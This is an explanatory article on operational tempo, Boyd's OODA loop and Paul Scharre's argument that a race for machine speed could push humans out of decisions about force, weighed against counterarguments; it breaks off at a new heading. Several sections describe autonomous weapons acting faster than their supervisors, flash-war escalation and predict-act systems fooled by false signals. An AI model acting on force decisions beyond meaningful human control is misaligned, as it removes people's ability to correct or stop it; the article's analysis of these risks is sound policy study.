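# Operational tempo and the argument that AI speed pushes humans out of war decisions

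## What operational tempo means and where the idea came from

Operational tempo is the rate and rhythm of a force's military activity relative to its adversary's. An army has the higher tempo if it can keep seeing, deciding and acting before its opponent has finished responding to its last move. The modern form of the idea comes mostly from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who turned to military theory in the 1970s, and it now appears throughout the doctrine (the official teaching on how to fight) of the US Marine Corps and of NATO. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and others make the disputed argument that artificial intelligence turns the competition over tempo into a race that takes decisions about force away from people. Whether it does depends largely on which decisions are speeding up, because a gun firing at an incoming missile, a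 staff choosing targets and a government deciding whether to fight or stop work on very different timescales.

### Tempo, speed and timing

*Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic manual, defines tempo as speed over time, "the consistent ability to operate quickly". It distinguishes this from speed over distance, such as how fast a column covers ground. In both cases only relative speed matters, so slowing the enemy down is as good as moving faster. The Marine Corps' *Tactics* gives the Falklands War of 1982 as an example. British troops moved slowly over bad ground, carrying much of their equipment on their backs, but the Argentines hardly moved once they had taken up their positions. The British were therefore faster and kept the initiative.

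NATO's definition is harder to pin down. In The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Canadian officer Alastair Luft quotes the alliance's 2019 planning doctrine, which defines tempo as "the rate or rhythm of activity relative to the adversary's". NATO has since replaced that edition. Neither its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) nor its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines tempo in its list of terms, although the 2025 text still calls for planning "at an appropriate tempo". Both lists include a vaguer phrase, "speed of relevance", in the definition of multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The 2019 wording is more useful and nearly matches the US Army's definition, which The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance* (2019) gives as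 the rate of speed and rhythm of operations over time with respect to the enemy.

The word "rhythm" in these definitions implies timing, which sometimes means waiting. The U.S. Marine Corps warns that a defender who counterattacks too early only pushes the attacker back, when a later blow might have cut the attacker off. People must also rest and vehicles need fuel, so even a force with a high tempo may spend much of the day standing still. The skill lies in going fast when it matters and recovering when it does no harm. NATO uses the term "operational pause" for deliberately stopping some activities to rebuild strength.

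Some military writers also separate speed from tempo by level of command. *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of expertise on command and control, uses "speed" for the level of the sensor and the shooter, where AI already helps to close the gap between detection and attack in near real time. It uses "tempo" for higher levels, where commanders run campaigns and the quality and timing of their assessments matter more than a quick decision. The Marines distinguish the levels less sharply and also apply "tempo" to battalions and squadrons.

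In military use, "operational tempo", shortened to "optempo", also often means how much a force deploys, trains and runs its equipment, such as a ship's days at sea or a brigade's months away from home. This sense measures the strain on a force, not its speed relative to an opponent, so a brigade with an exhausting optempo can still be the slower side in a battle.

### Boyd's path from the cockpit to a theory of conflict

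Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War without shooting anyone down. In *Opening the Loop*, the Marine officer Ian Brown writes that Boyd then went to the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada, where he had a standing forty-dollar bet that he could get behind any other pilot within forty seconds. Boyd wrote a manual of fighter tactics and then worked out a way to calculate an aircraft's performance from its design.

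In the Korean War, the main enemy fighter, the MiG-15, climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86 and turned better in a sustained turn, yet the U.S. Marine Corps puts the American kill ratio at about ten to one. It attributes this to the F-86's powerful hydraulic controls, which let it switch between manoeuvres more quickly, and its bubble canopy, which gave the pilot a better view. American pilots drew the MiGs through a series of manoeuvres until the MiGs fell behind. The case illustrates how an aircraft that changes manoeuvres faster can beat one with better raw performance. It is weaker as proof, because a kill ratio has many causes, including pilot training.

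After retiring as a colonel in 1975, Boyd generalised his ideas in an essay called "Destruction and Creation". He argued that people survive by acting on mental pictures of the world, and that these pictures become less accurate if people only refine them from within. His remedy was to keep breaking the pictures up and rebuilding them with new observations. He cited Gödel's proof about the limits of formal systems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics in support. Those results are about mathematics and physics, so they can only be analogies when applied to a military headquarters, but his practical point does not depend on them.

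In "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing he gave hundreds of times, Boyd applied the argument to warfare from Sun Tzu to modern guerrillas. According to Brown, the winners who interested Boyd avoided the enemy's strength and used ambiguity, mobility and sudden violence so that what the enemy believed no longer matched what was happening. Greenwood and Hoffman admire Boyd, but in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* they accept that his choice of cases showed some bias. They also note that some scholars doubt whether lessons from a cockpit scale up to whole campaigns.

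The US Marine Corps took up Boyd's ideas more fully than any other service. According to the Marine Corps Association, General Alfred Gray made manoeuvre warfare official doctrine in 1989 with the first version of *Warfighting*, and General Charles Krulak oversaw a 1997 revision that kept its essence. Manoeuvre warfare aims to stop an enemy force from functioning as a whole, rather than destroy it piece by piece as attrition does. The Corps therefore describes tempo as a weapon, often the most important one, and explains Boyd's cycle in a note to its definition of the term. Breaking Defense reported in March 2023 that the Corps had not updated the 1997 version. Greenwood and Hoffman point out that Boyd's thinking also influenced the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine, and NATO credits him by name.

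### The OODA loop in its two versions

Boyd saw conflict as a contest between cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called OODA loops after the initials of the four steps. In the popular version, the steps simply follow one another. Suppose a commander observes vehicles on a road through a drone, then orients by working out that they are the head of a brigade making for a bridge. The commander then decides to block the bridge, and acts. In *MCDP 6*, the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on command and control, acting includes passing the decision on, supervising the people who carry it out and watching the results. Those results create a new situation, so the commander observes again.

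People can easily reduce this version to a simple rule: go around the loop faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fastest Wins* reported that a US Air Force general told a conference, "The fastest OODA loop wins."

Boyd first drew the loop himself in 1995, two years before he died, and his sketch is much more complicated than a circle. Orientation dominates it. This is where people combine new information with their culture, knowledge and past experience, and the resulting understanding shapes what they look for, which options occur to them and how they act. One arrow runs straight from orientation to action, because a trained pilot can break away from a missile without stopping to choose. Feedback from decisions, actions and the changing situation flows continuously into observation. Greenwood and Hoffman quote Boyd as saying, "You're always orienting." Luft, in The Strategy Bridge,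 compares the process to the scientific method, in which a decision is a hypothesis and an action tests it.

A commander with the four-step version in mind will try to shorten the cycle. One who knows the fuller sketch will worry first about whether the orientation is right, and will vary the pace so that the enemy cannot find a pattern in it. Brown insists that Boyd never thought greater absolute speed was enough, a point that critics of speed as a goal have since taken much further. NATO uses the loop more to understand how the opponent thinks than to measure speed, and it identifies ways to interfere at every step. For instance, a force can jam sensors to disrupt observation or stage a deception to disrupt orientation.

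### Getting inside an opponent's loop

*The OODA Loop, Pt. 2* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2013) quotes Boyd's advice to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's loop. Getting inside means that the situation has changed by the time the adversary acts on its understanding of it. For example, if Blue needs two hours to go from observation to action and Red needs six, Blue can change the situation before Red acts on what it observed.

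| Time | Blue (two-hour cycle) | Red (six-hour cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Has a column at the north bridge | Sees the column and begins planning to block the bridge |
| 08:00 | Leaves a few vehicles there and sends the rest south | Is still planning |
| 10:00 | Crosses the river at a ford | Is still planning |
| 12:00 | Cuts Red's supply road | Puts its reserve at the north bridge |

Red's plan suited the situation at 06:00, but by noon Blue has made three moves and Red's reserve is guarding a bridge that Blue no longer needs. The number of moves is the length of the slower cycle divided by the length of the faster one, here six hours divided by two. At noon Red sees the cut road and orders the reserve back to reopen it. That order takes effect at 18:00, after Blue has made three more moves.

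The U.S. Marine Corps attributes to Boyd the further claim that the faster side's advantage grows with each cycle. The arithmetic supports only part of this. Blue's lead in completed moves does grow, from three against one to six against two, but each of Red's answers is still six hours out of date. That delay grows only if Red slows down, perhaps because reports contradict one another or units are in the wrong place. If confusion stretches Red's cycle to eight hours, its answers come four Blue moves late. Boyd wanted to cause this spiral into disorder, which requires moves that surprise the enemy as well as quick ones.

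Now suppose Blue is the one with the wrong picture. It mistakes some decoy vehicles in a village for Red's reserve. At 06:00 it starts preparing to shell them and sends a patrol to check. The patrol needs five hours to get there and report. On a two-hour cycle, Blue shells the village at 08:00, takes the smoke as a sign of success, and shells it again at 10:00. The patrol's report arrives at 11:00. A commander on a six-hour cycle would have had the report an hour before the first shelling, due at 12:00. A fast cycle corrects mistakes sooner when the correcting information arrives just as fast. When the information arrives more slowly, or nobody uses it to revise the orientation, a fast cycle only repeats the error sooner and more often.

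### Another kind of loop: the vocabulary of human control

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from engineering rather than from Boyd's OODA loop. A control loop is a system that measures something, acts on the measurement and then measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The phrase describes a person's place in such a system and need not refer to Boyd's loop. For example, the control loop may belong to a single gun, while the army's OODA loop takes days.

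With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. An armed drone's software may follow a truck, but the pilot must release the missile. With a human on the loop, the system can attack without asking, but a person supervises and can stop it. For example, a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode might fire on incoming missiles while a sailor watches the screen with a switch within reach. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. An example is a munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, with no radio link for calling it off. A system that acts fast enough can also put its supervisor out of the loop. If the ship's gun completes its engagement in two seconds and the sailor needs three to react, the sailor is out of the loop despite having a switch.

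An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The circling munition and the ship's gun in automatic mode are both autonomous weapons, even if a person supervises the gun. A missile that homes in on an aircraft is not one if a pilot selected that aircraft as the target.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people to approve, but does not carry out attacks itself. For example, a program might search hours of drone video and give an officer a ranked list of probable artillery positions. NATO's 2026 doctrine includes the integration of AI targeting support among the matters that planners should consider.

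Meaningful human control is a standard for judging any of these arrangements. It requires that people have enough information, time and authority to decide on a use of force rather than just confirm it. An officer has this control if they can examine the images behind a recommended target and the estimate of civilians nearby, have time to question both, and may refuse. An officer who gets a set of coordinates and ten seconds to press "approve" is in the loop by definition but lacks meaningful control. Ten seconds leave little room for deliberation, and NATO describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity".

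A person can therefore be absent from one loop and present in another. The ship's gun may fire by itself, but a captain chose to switch it to automatic and a government chose to send the ship. Software's role is harder to notice in the case of the officer with the ranked list, who approves every strike after software has done the observing and much of the orienting. In Boyd's sketch, orienting shapes all the other steps.

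## The argument that a race for speed removes human control

Paul Scharre fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He argues that military competition could push people out of decisions about force even if no government wants that result. He made the case at length in *Army of None* (2018), refined it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and returned to it in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, the podcast of a careers charity, in December 2025. The argument has five premises:

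1. Machines can make some combat decisions faster than people can.
2. The faster side gains an advantage.
3. A slower rival must therefore automate too, or accept the disadvantage.
4. Each time one side matches the other, machines take over more decisions that people used to make.
5. Once both sides have automated, neither is ahead, and both have less control over the fighting than before.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre expected the best decisions to come from people and machines together, not from machines alone, but he treated machines as faster than people. A force could therefore feel compelled to automate even if its decisions got worse. Speed does not always help, but this pressure exists if speed helps often enough that commanders fear being slower.

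Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he could imagine machine control spreading from today's automatic missile defences to thousands of drones fighting along a whole front, with people directing them like a coach on the sidelines. The forces would then be operating "inside" their own political leaders' decision cycle, which is what Boyd wanted to do to the enemy. A government might order a halt, but the fighting could escalate several times before the order took effect. Fast weapons would not be enough to cause this unless machines also chose targets and set the pace of operations across much of the war.

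### Terminators, the singularity and hyperwar

Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's Army Command College, described a similar future in a 2016 article. Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an extract from his later book *Four Battlegrounds*, quotes Chen's prediction that combat will speed up until it reaches a "singularity", when the human brain can no longer cope and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Elsa Kania reported the idea in English in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for CNAS. Chen was speculating, and his article is not evidence that China plans to fight this way.

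In May 2016 Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, "even if they're bad". General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, called this the Terminator conundrum. Work's question poses a harder problem than Chen's prediction because a machine could win by being faster even if it is otherwise worse than the people it replaces.

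The retired Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain introduced the term "hyperwar" in 2017. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, defines it as conflict so automated that it would "collapse the decision action loop" and eventually minimise human control over most decisions. He imagines a battlefield divided into a grid, with software comparing the strength of the two sides in every square. A machine could continually recalculate thousands of squares and move forces in response, but no human commander could follow the numbers.

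Husain and Scharre make much the same prediction but draw opposite lessons from it. Scharre calls the loss of control "profound and troubling", while Husain asks why the United States is not moving faster to embrace the inevitable. Husain ran an AI company and so had a commercial interest in faster adoption, but his conclusion does follow from the premises. If rivals are certain to automate, the slow side suffers most, so a country that expects the race has a reason to join it.

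### A security dilemma instead of an arms race

Scharre nevertheless denies that the United States and China are in an AI arms race in the usual sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses a 1979 definition by the scholar Michael Wallace, which requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Bloomberg Government estimated US defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget. In December 2025 Scharre still said "clearly not an arms race", although he was relying on Bloomberg's work from some years before.

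Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival's response cancels the advantage and leaves both sides with a worse kind of war. Scharre cites poison gas in the First World War as a precedent. Fear of French work on gas helped spur Germany to develop its own, and soldiers on both sides suffered more, but neither side gained a significant advantage.

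Scharre's idea of an "arms race in speed" comes from biology, where predators and prey can both evolve to run faster without either pulling ahead.

### Testing the logic with a two-player game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates what the argument depends on. Blue and Red each choose either to stay slow, keeping people in their decisions, or to automate. If both stay slow, each scores 0. A side that automates alone gains an advantage *g* but loses *c* through machine errors and lost control, and its slow rival loses *l*. If both automate, the advantages cancel out and each scores −*c*. Let *g* be 3 and *l* be 4.

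| Cost *c* | Automate against a slow rival (*g* − *c*) | Stay slow against a slow rival | Automate against an automated rival (−*c*) | Stay slow against an automated rival (−*l*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −4 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | −5 | −4 |

When *c* is 1, each side does better by automating, whatever its rival does. So both automate and score −1, although both would have scored 0 by staying slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising restraint does not solve it, because each side still does better by breaking the promise.

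When *c* is 3.5, each side does best to match what it expects its rival to do. It is stable for both to stay slow or for both to automate, and which outcome results depends on whether the sides trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, Blue does better to automate once it thinks Red is more likely than not to do so.

When *c* is 5, staying slow is better whatever the rival does. If Red automates, Blue loses 4 by staying slow and 5 by automating too.

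Scharre's warning that rational states could race to a result that is worse for all of them assumes that *c* is low, such as 1. His remedies fit a *c* of 3.5 better. He wants states to be more open about how they test military AI, to tell rivals that they value human control and to avoid talk of an arms race. These steps help only if a state would prefer to stay slow when it trusts the other side to do the same. On nuclear weapons, he reasons as if *c* were 5. He told 80,000 Hours that if the United States thought automating nuclear launch unwise, it would not do so just because another country had. The pressure to automate may therefore be strong for firing a ship's gun, weaker for drawing up a list of targets and absent for deciding to start a nuclear war.

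The size of *g* is also open to doubt. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model four months later. A short lead would make automating alone less attractive. However, copying a model is easier than reorganising an army around it, and Scharre thinks the military competition is mainly about reorganising.

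### From flash crash to flash war

A flash war would be a rapid, unintended escalation caused by automated systems reacting to one another. Scharre takes the idea from financial markets, where programs already trade in microseconds, and especially from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

By Scharre's account, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when the investment firm Waddell & Reed started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, which gave the other programs more contracts to resell. A sale of this size normally took hours, but this one took 20 minutes, at a time when investors were already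 nervous about European debt and buyers were scarce.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official findings on what happened next. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the contracts fell about 3 per cent. High-frequency traders then traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same ones back and forth. The fall pulled down the wider stock market, where some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

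At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let buyers return, which led to the recovery. The company has an interest in promoting that explanation, but the timing is consistent with it. The industry's regulator and the exchanges later cancelled tens of thousands of trades.

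Prices can spiral upward even in a simple market. In Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes two booksellers whose programs priced a textbook about flies. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's new price. The product of the two figures is about 1.268, so prices rose about 27 per cent a round. Each rule made some sense alone. The first rule undercut a competitor, and Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if an order came in.

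The price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that somebody finally noticed, and the next day the sellers' prices dropped to $106.23 and $134.97. Rising 27 per cent a round, the price of a $135 book reaches that peak in about 51 rounds. That would take seven weeks at one round a day, or less than a minute at one round a second.

If two countries programmed their border drones to answer any attack with slightly more force than they received, each government could call its own rule self-defence, but the two rules together would cause escalation without limit. Heather Roff, who researches the ethics of new technology, gave Scharre a similar example, in which machines patrol both sides of the India-Pakistan border with permission to escalate and links to other weapons.

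Regulators and exchanges can stop everyone in a market from trading at once. After the Flash Crash, CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported a new rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. These "circuit breakers" often trip, and did so more than 1,200 times on one day in August 2015. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre points out that battlefields have no such safeguard, because no authority can pause both armies and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. He has suggested that states build limits into their own weapons. Bradford Tousley, then an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, agreed that war has no "time out" but was not worried about a flash war, since even a hypersonic missile takes minutes to arrive.

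No flash war has happened, and Scharre accepts that history offers no real examples of accidental wars. He also doubts that a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. But the market cases show that sensible rules can combine to produce a result nobody wanted, faster than anyone can step in. They also suggest that the drawbacks of automating may be greater when both sides do it. Suppose that in the game these drawbacks subtract 1 from the payoff of a side that automates alone, but 5 from each side's payoff if both automate. A side then does best to automate if its rival stays slow, and to stay slow if its rival automates. Each side would want to automate first and hope that the other held back.

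### What Petrov noticed

Scharre opens *Army of None* with a case in which a person did have time to step in. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The system gave the warning its highest confidence level. Petrov knew that the system was new and might be faulty, and it made no sense to him that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He telephoned the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

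An engineer could have programmed the system to check the radars, but the doubts that led Petrov to check them would have been much harder to write down in advance. They came from his general knowledge of new equipment and of how a country would start a nuclear war. In Boyd's terms, Petrov was orienting, using what the satellites had observed.

The software of 1983 is a poor guide to what AI can do today. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that a modern language model might reason as Petrov did, Scharre agreed that it might but asked how reliably. Nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train or test one on. People are also unreliable. Petrov's judgement was close to a coin toss, and another officer might have passed the warning on. In the same decade, Soviet intelligence officers filled a computer system for predicting an American attack with worthless reports because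 their superiors rewarded them for filing. Petrov's case therefore supports leaving time to doubt a warning more than it supports always trusting people over machines.

### Scharre's timetable and the Pentagon's hurry

Scharre thinks the loss of control might take several decades. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he expected the next five to ten years to bring many more drones but only isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Turning a satellite image into an artillery target might take minutes instead of hours. He put small swarms and wider use of autonomous weapons 15 to 20 years away, and something like a battlefield singularity 30 or 40 years away. He expected the singularity to come much sooner in cyberspace.

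Those dates depend mostly on how slowly armed forces change. He put the US military five and perhaps ten years behind the leading AI because of slow purchasing and old habits. AI itself has moved faster than he predicted, and things he had expected by 2040 are already happening. If a government made its forces adopt AI much faster, he would have to move his dates earlier.

In the AI strategy that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued on 9 January (Department of War 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins". He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as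 saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported on 30 September that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, reported that it is due to start in late 2027 and will promote autonomous and robotic systems across the services. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials had set deadlines for the next steps.

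Most of the speed in Hegseth's strategy concerns how fast software reaches the troops. He does not order commanders to drop human approval of attacks, or mention such approval at all. The project closest to the tempo of combat is Agent Network, which will develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

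*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* treats rushed fielding as a separate danger from faster combat. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The two dangers can add up. In the game, skipping tests raises *c* by an unknown amount.

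Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* found the same trade-off in another strategy, which covers warships and Marine units. In the game, this is a claim that *l* is larger than *c*. That is true whether *c* is 1 or 3.5, so it justifies automating only if the rival is likely to automate too.

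Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's words and warn that talk of a race can create one, because each government reads the other's investment as a threat and speeds up in response. When *c* is 3.5, such talk could push each side's estimate of the other past the tipping point of one half. Beliefs about China matter for the same reason. Scharre often hears in Washington that China will automate more readily because its leaders distrust their own people. But he told 80,000 Hours that the current and former Chinese officers he meets are sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it. Their comments to an American researcher are weak evidence of how China would fight, but they don't support the assumption that China will automate first.

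## The argument that people can stay in control of faster wars

People can supervise AI, as some officers want, only if combat leaves them time. Bradford Tousley, the DARPA official who was not worried about a flash war, thought it usually would. A computer can speed up the decision to launch a missile but not the missile's flight, and Tousley told Scharre that even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to travel 700 miles.

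Tousley's figure allows too much time. It works out to 2,100 miles an hour, but "hypersonic" usually means at least five times the speed of sound, which is well over 3,000 miles an hour. At that speed the trip takes about 12 minutes, which is still enough time for a person to do a good deal.

### A time budget for three attacks

A defender's decision time is roughly the distance at which it detects the missile divided by the missile's speed, minus the time an interceptor needs to reach the missile. The figures below are invented but plausible.

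| Attack | Detection distance | Speed (miles per second) | Time to arrival | Time to intercept | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile flying just above the sea | 18 miles | 0.45 | 40 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| Hypersonic missile, detected at launch | 700 miles | 1 | 11 min 40 s | 3 min | 8 min 40 s |
| The same hypersonic missile, detected late | 250 miles | 1 | 4 min 10 s | 3 min | 1 min 10 s |

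A ship's radar cannot see an anti-ship missile until it comes over the horizon. If the crew then has fifteen seconds to respond, they can press a button but not investigate, and if four missiles arrive together, they have less than four seconds for each. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that many countries have automatic defences, supervised by people, to keep simultaneous attacks from overwhelming their ships and bases.

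An officer with more than eight minutes could telephone a radar station, as Petrov did. Late detection takes away most of that time, even though the missile is no faster. Tousley's objection therefore depends on sensors as much as on missiles, and a government can give its officers more time by improving its sensors or keeping its forces further from the enemy's.

Flight time also slows escalation if each side waits for the other's weapons to land. The two booksellers' programs needed about 51 rounds to reach their absurd price, which would take about ten hours at 12 minutes a round. But if each side's system answers a launch as soon as it detects one, both sides could fire several times while the first missiles were still in the air, and nobody could take those shots back unless the missiles had a link for aborting them. Between drones patrolling a mile apart, there is almost no flight time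 to slow escalation. Tousley's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear of a flash war between distant forces that wait for confirmation, but a much weaker one for forces at close range.

### Cyberspace and electronic warfare

A signal covers 700 miles in about four thousandths of a second, so distance gives no protection against it. *A sober treatise on the future of warfare warns of the perils* (Lucas, 2018), a review of Scharre's book, predicted that cyberattacks and countermeasures would soon follow one another too quickly for people to respond. Electronic warfare has the same problem. If a radar changes frequency many times a second, a jammer has to follow it automatically because no operator could retune it by hand fast enough.

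Automated counter-attack is the most dangerous case. Suppose a program detects an intrusion and disables the computer it came from. Attackers often work through other people's machines, so the program might shut down a hospital's network in a neutral country. An attacker could choose the route to provoke this. If the neutral country has a similar program, the two can start a loop like the booksellers'. A program that only disconnects its owner's machines is much safer, since somebody can reconnect them later.

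The exception is narrower than it looks, though. Getting into a well-defended network can take weeks or months, during which people can decide whether to go ahead with the attack. Even if the programs then attack and defend in milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, a government doesn't have to decide that quickly whether to retaliate with missiles.

### Why a faster decision may be worse

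It may be a mistake to let a machine act even when it can act sooner than a person. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that people who treat Boyd's loop as a race neglect orientation. In Johnson's view, automation helps most when the information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable. Often neither condition holds in war, because the enemy reacts and tries to deceive. Johnson concludes that human judgement becomes more important as armed forces use more AI.

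Johnson wrote a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since become much better at unfamiliar problems. That weakens his claim that machines cannot make such judgements. His point about information is less affected. In the earlier example of the decoys in the village, no program could have worked out at 08:00 what the patrol would report at 11:00, however well it reasoned.

He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its parts affect one another too quickly for anyone to contain a fault. Tightly coupled systems need an immediate response from the centre, but complex ones need people near the fault who are free to improvise, so a system that is both is hard to manage either centrally or locally. Johnson uses this to defend human judgement, but it also supports Scharre's fear that linked machines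 will fail too fast for anyone to use that judgement.

Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, likewise defends Boyd while sharing Scharre's fear. He describes the loop's collapse in three steps. Software first merges observing and orienting into "recognition", as when an F-35 combines its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. It then predicts what the enemy might do. Finally, it goes straight from prediction to action whenever its confidence passes a level someone set beforehand. White calls this "predict-act" and warns that an enemy could feed such a system false signals. He fears that in a nuclear crisis, one mistaken prediction could start a flash war within seconds.

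White says that armed forces already use predict-act systems, such as the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship defence system, Israel's Iron Dome and Ukrainian drones that guide themselves in the last part of an attack. But all of these predict where an object will be. The physics used to predict a missile's path can't predict whether an enemy general will change plans. In White's examples of software that forecasts an enemy's intentions, people still make the decision, although he expects commanders to approve more responses in advance. Machines take over the decision fully only at the level of the weapon in his examples, and he gives no case of a machine launching a campaign because it predicted one from the other side.

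A reader who replied to White objected that recognition is only better observation. In the reader's view, orientation includes noticing when something expected is missing and being willing to abandon one's own picture of the situation. The reader also pointed out that a confidence score depends on choices about data and enemy behaviour that people made months or years earlier. A program can report high confidence because the enemy is behaving exactly as its designers assumed, but an enemy carrying out a good deception would behave the same way.

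Scharre can reply that commanders may automate anyway, for fear of the fast but bad machines that worried Robert Work. But a slow force that is good at deception can make its opponent's speed a disadvantage. In the game in the previous section, that reduces *g*, the advantage of automating alone, and raises *c*, the loss from error. The objection should matter most for choosing targets and planning campaigns, and least for a ship's last defence, where waiting for better information may mean losing the ship.

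### Whether speed spreads upward

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, separate three stages of decision. A government decides to start an operation, commanders and their staffs choose targets, sometimes with decision-support software, and operators then use particular weapons, which may be autonomous to different degrees. Since the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System have been able to detect and fire at threats faster than any person could, but governments have not handed over the decision to go to war to machines as a result.

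Defensive guns are an easy case because they fire only when a target appears. Offensive weapons need a supply of targets, which can put pressure on the people who choose those targets. Suppose a force can strike five targets an hour, and one officer spends 12 minutes checking each. If better drones raise the rate to ten, the officer has only six minutes per target, but the commander could add a second officer and keep the 12 minutes. Even at 100 strikes an hour, 20 officers would be enough, and they would cost little compared with the strikes. A commander who values the checks can therefore afford to keep them as weapons get faster.

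Faster wars could influence political leaders by making them fear being hit first. A government that expects to lose most of its aircraft in the first hour of a war has a reason to attack first. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons could make crises less stable and lead to escalation in wartime. A crisis is stable in this sense when neither side feels pressed to strike before the other does.

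Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed country is in its second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Its leaders are under less pressure to act quickly, since waiting would not disarm them. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, so this is a prediction from theory.

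Johnson doubts that anyone can confine the effects of AI to the tactical level, because a minor clash can have large political consequences. For example, an autonomous boat that sinks a warship may leave two governments in a crisis neither chose. He is right about this, but governments need not make decisions as fast as the fighting happens. If both governments' main forces are safe, they can take a week to decide how to respond. The same incident could become much more dangerous if one side fears losing its forces overnight.

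### Control set in advance

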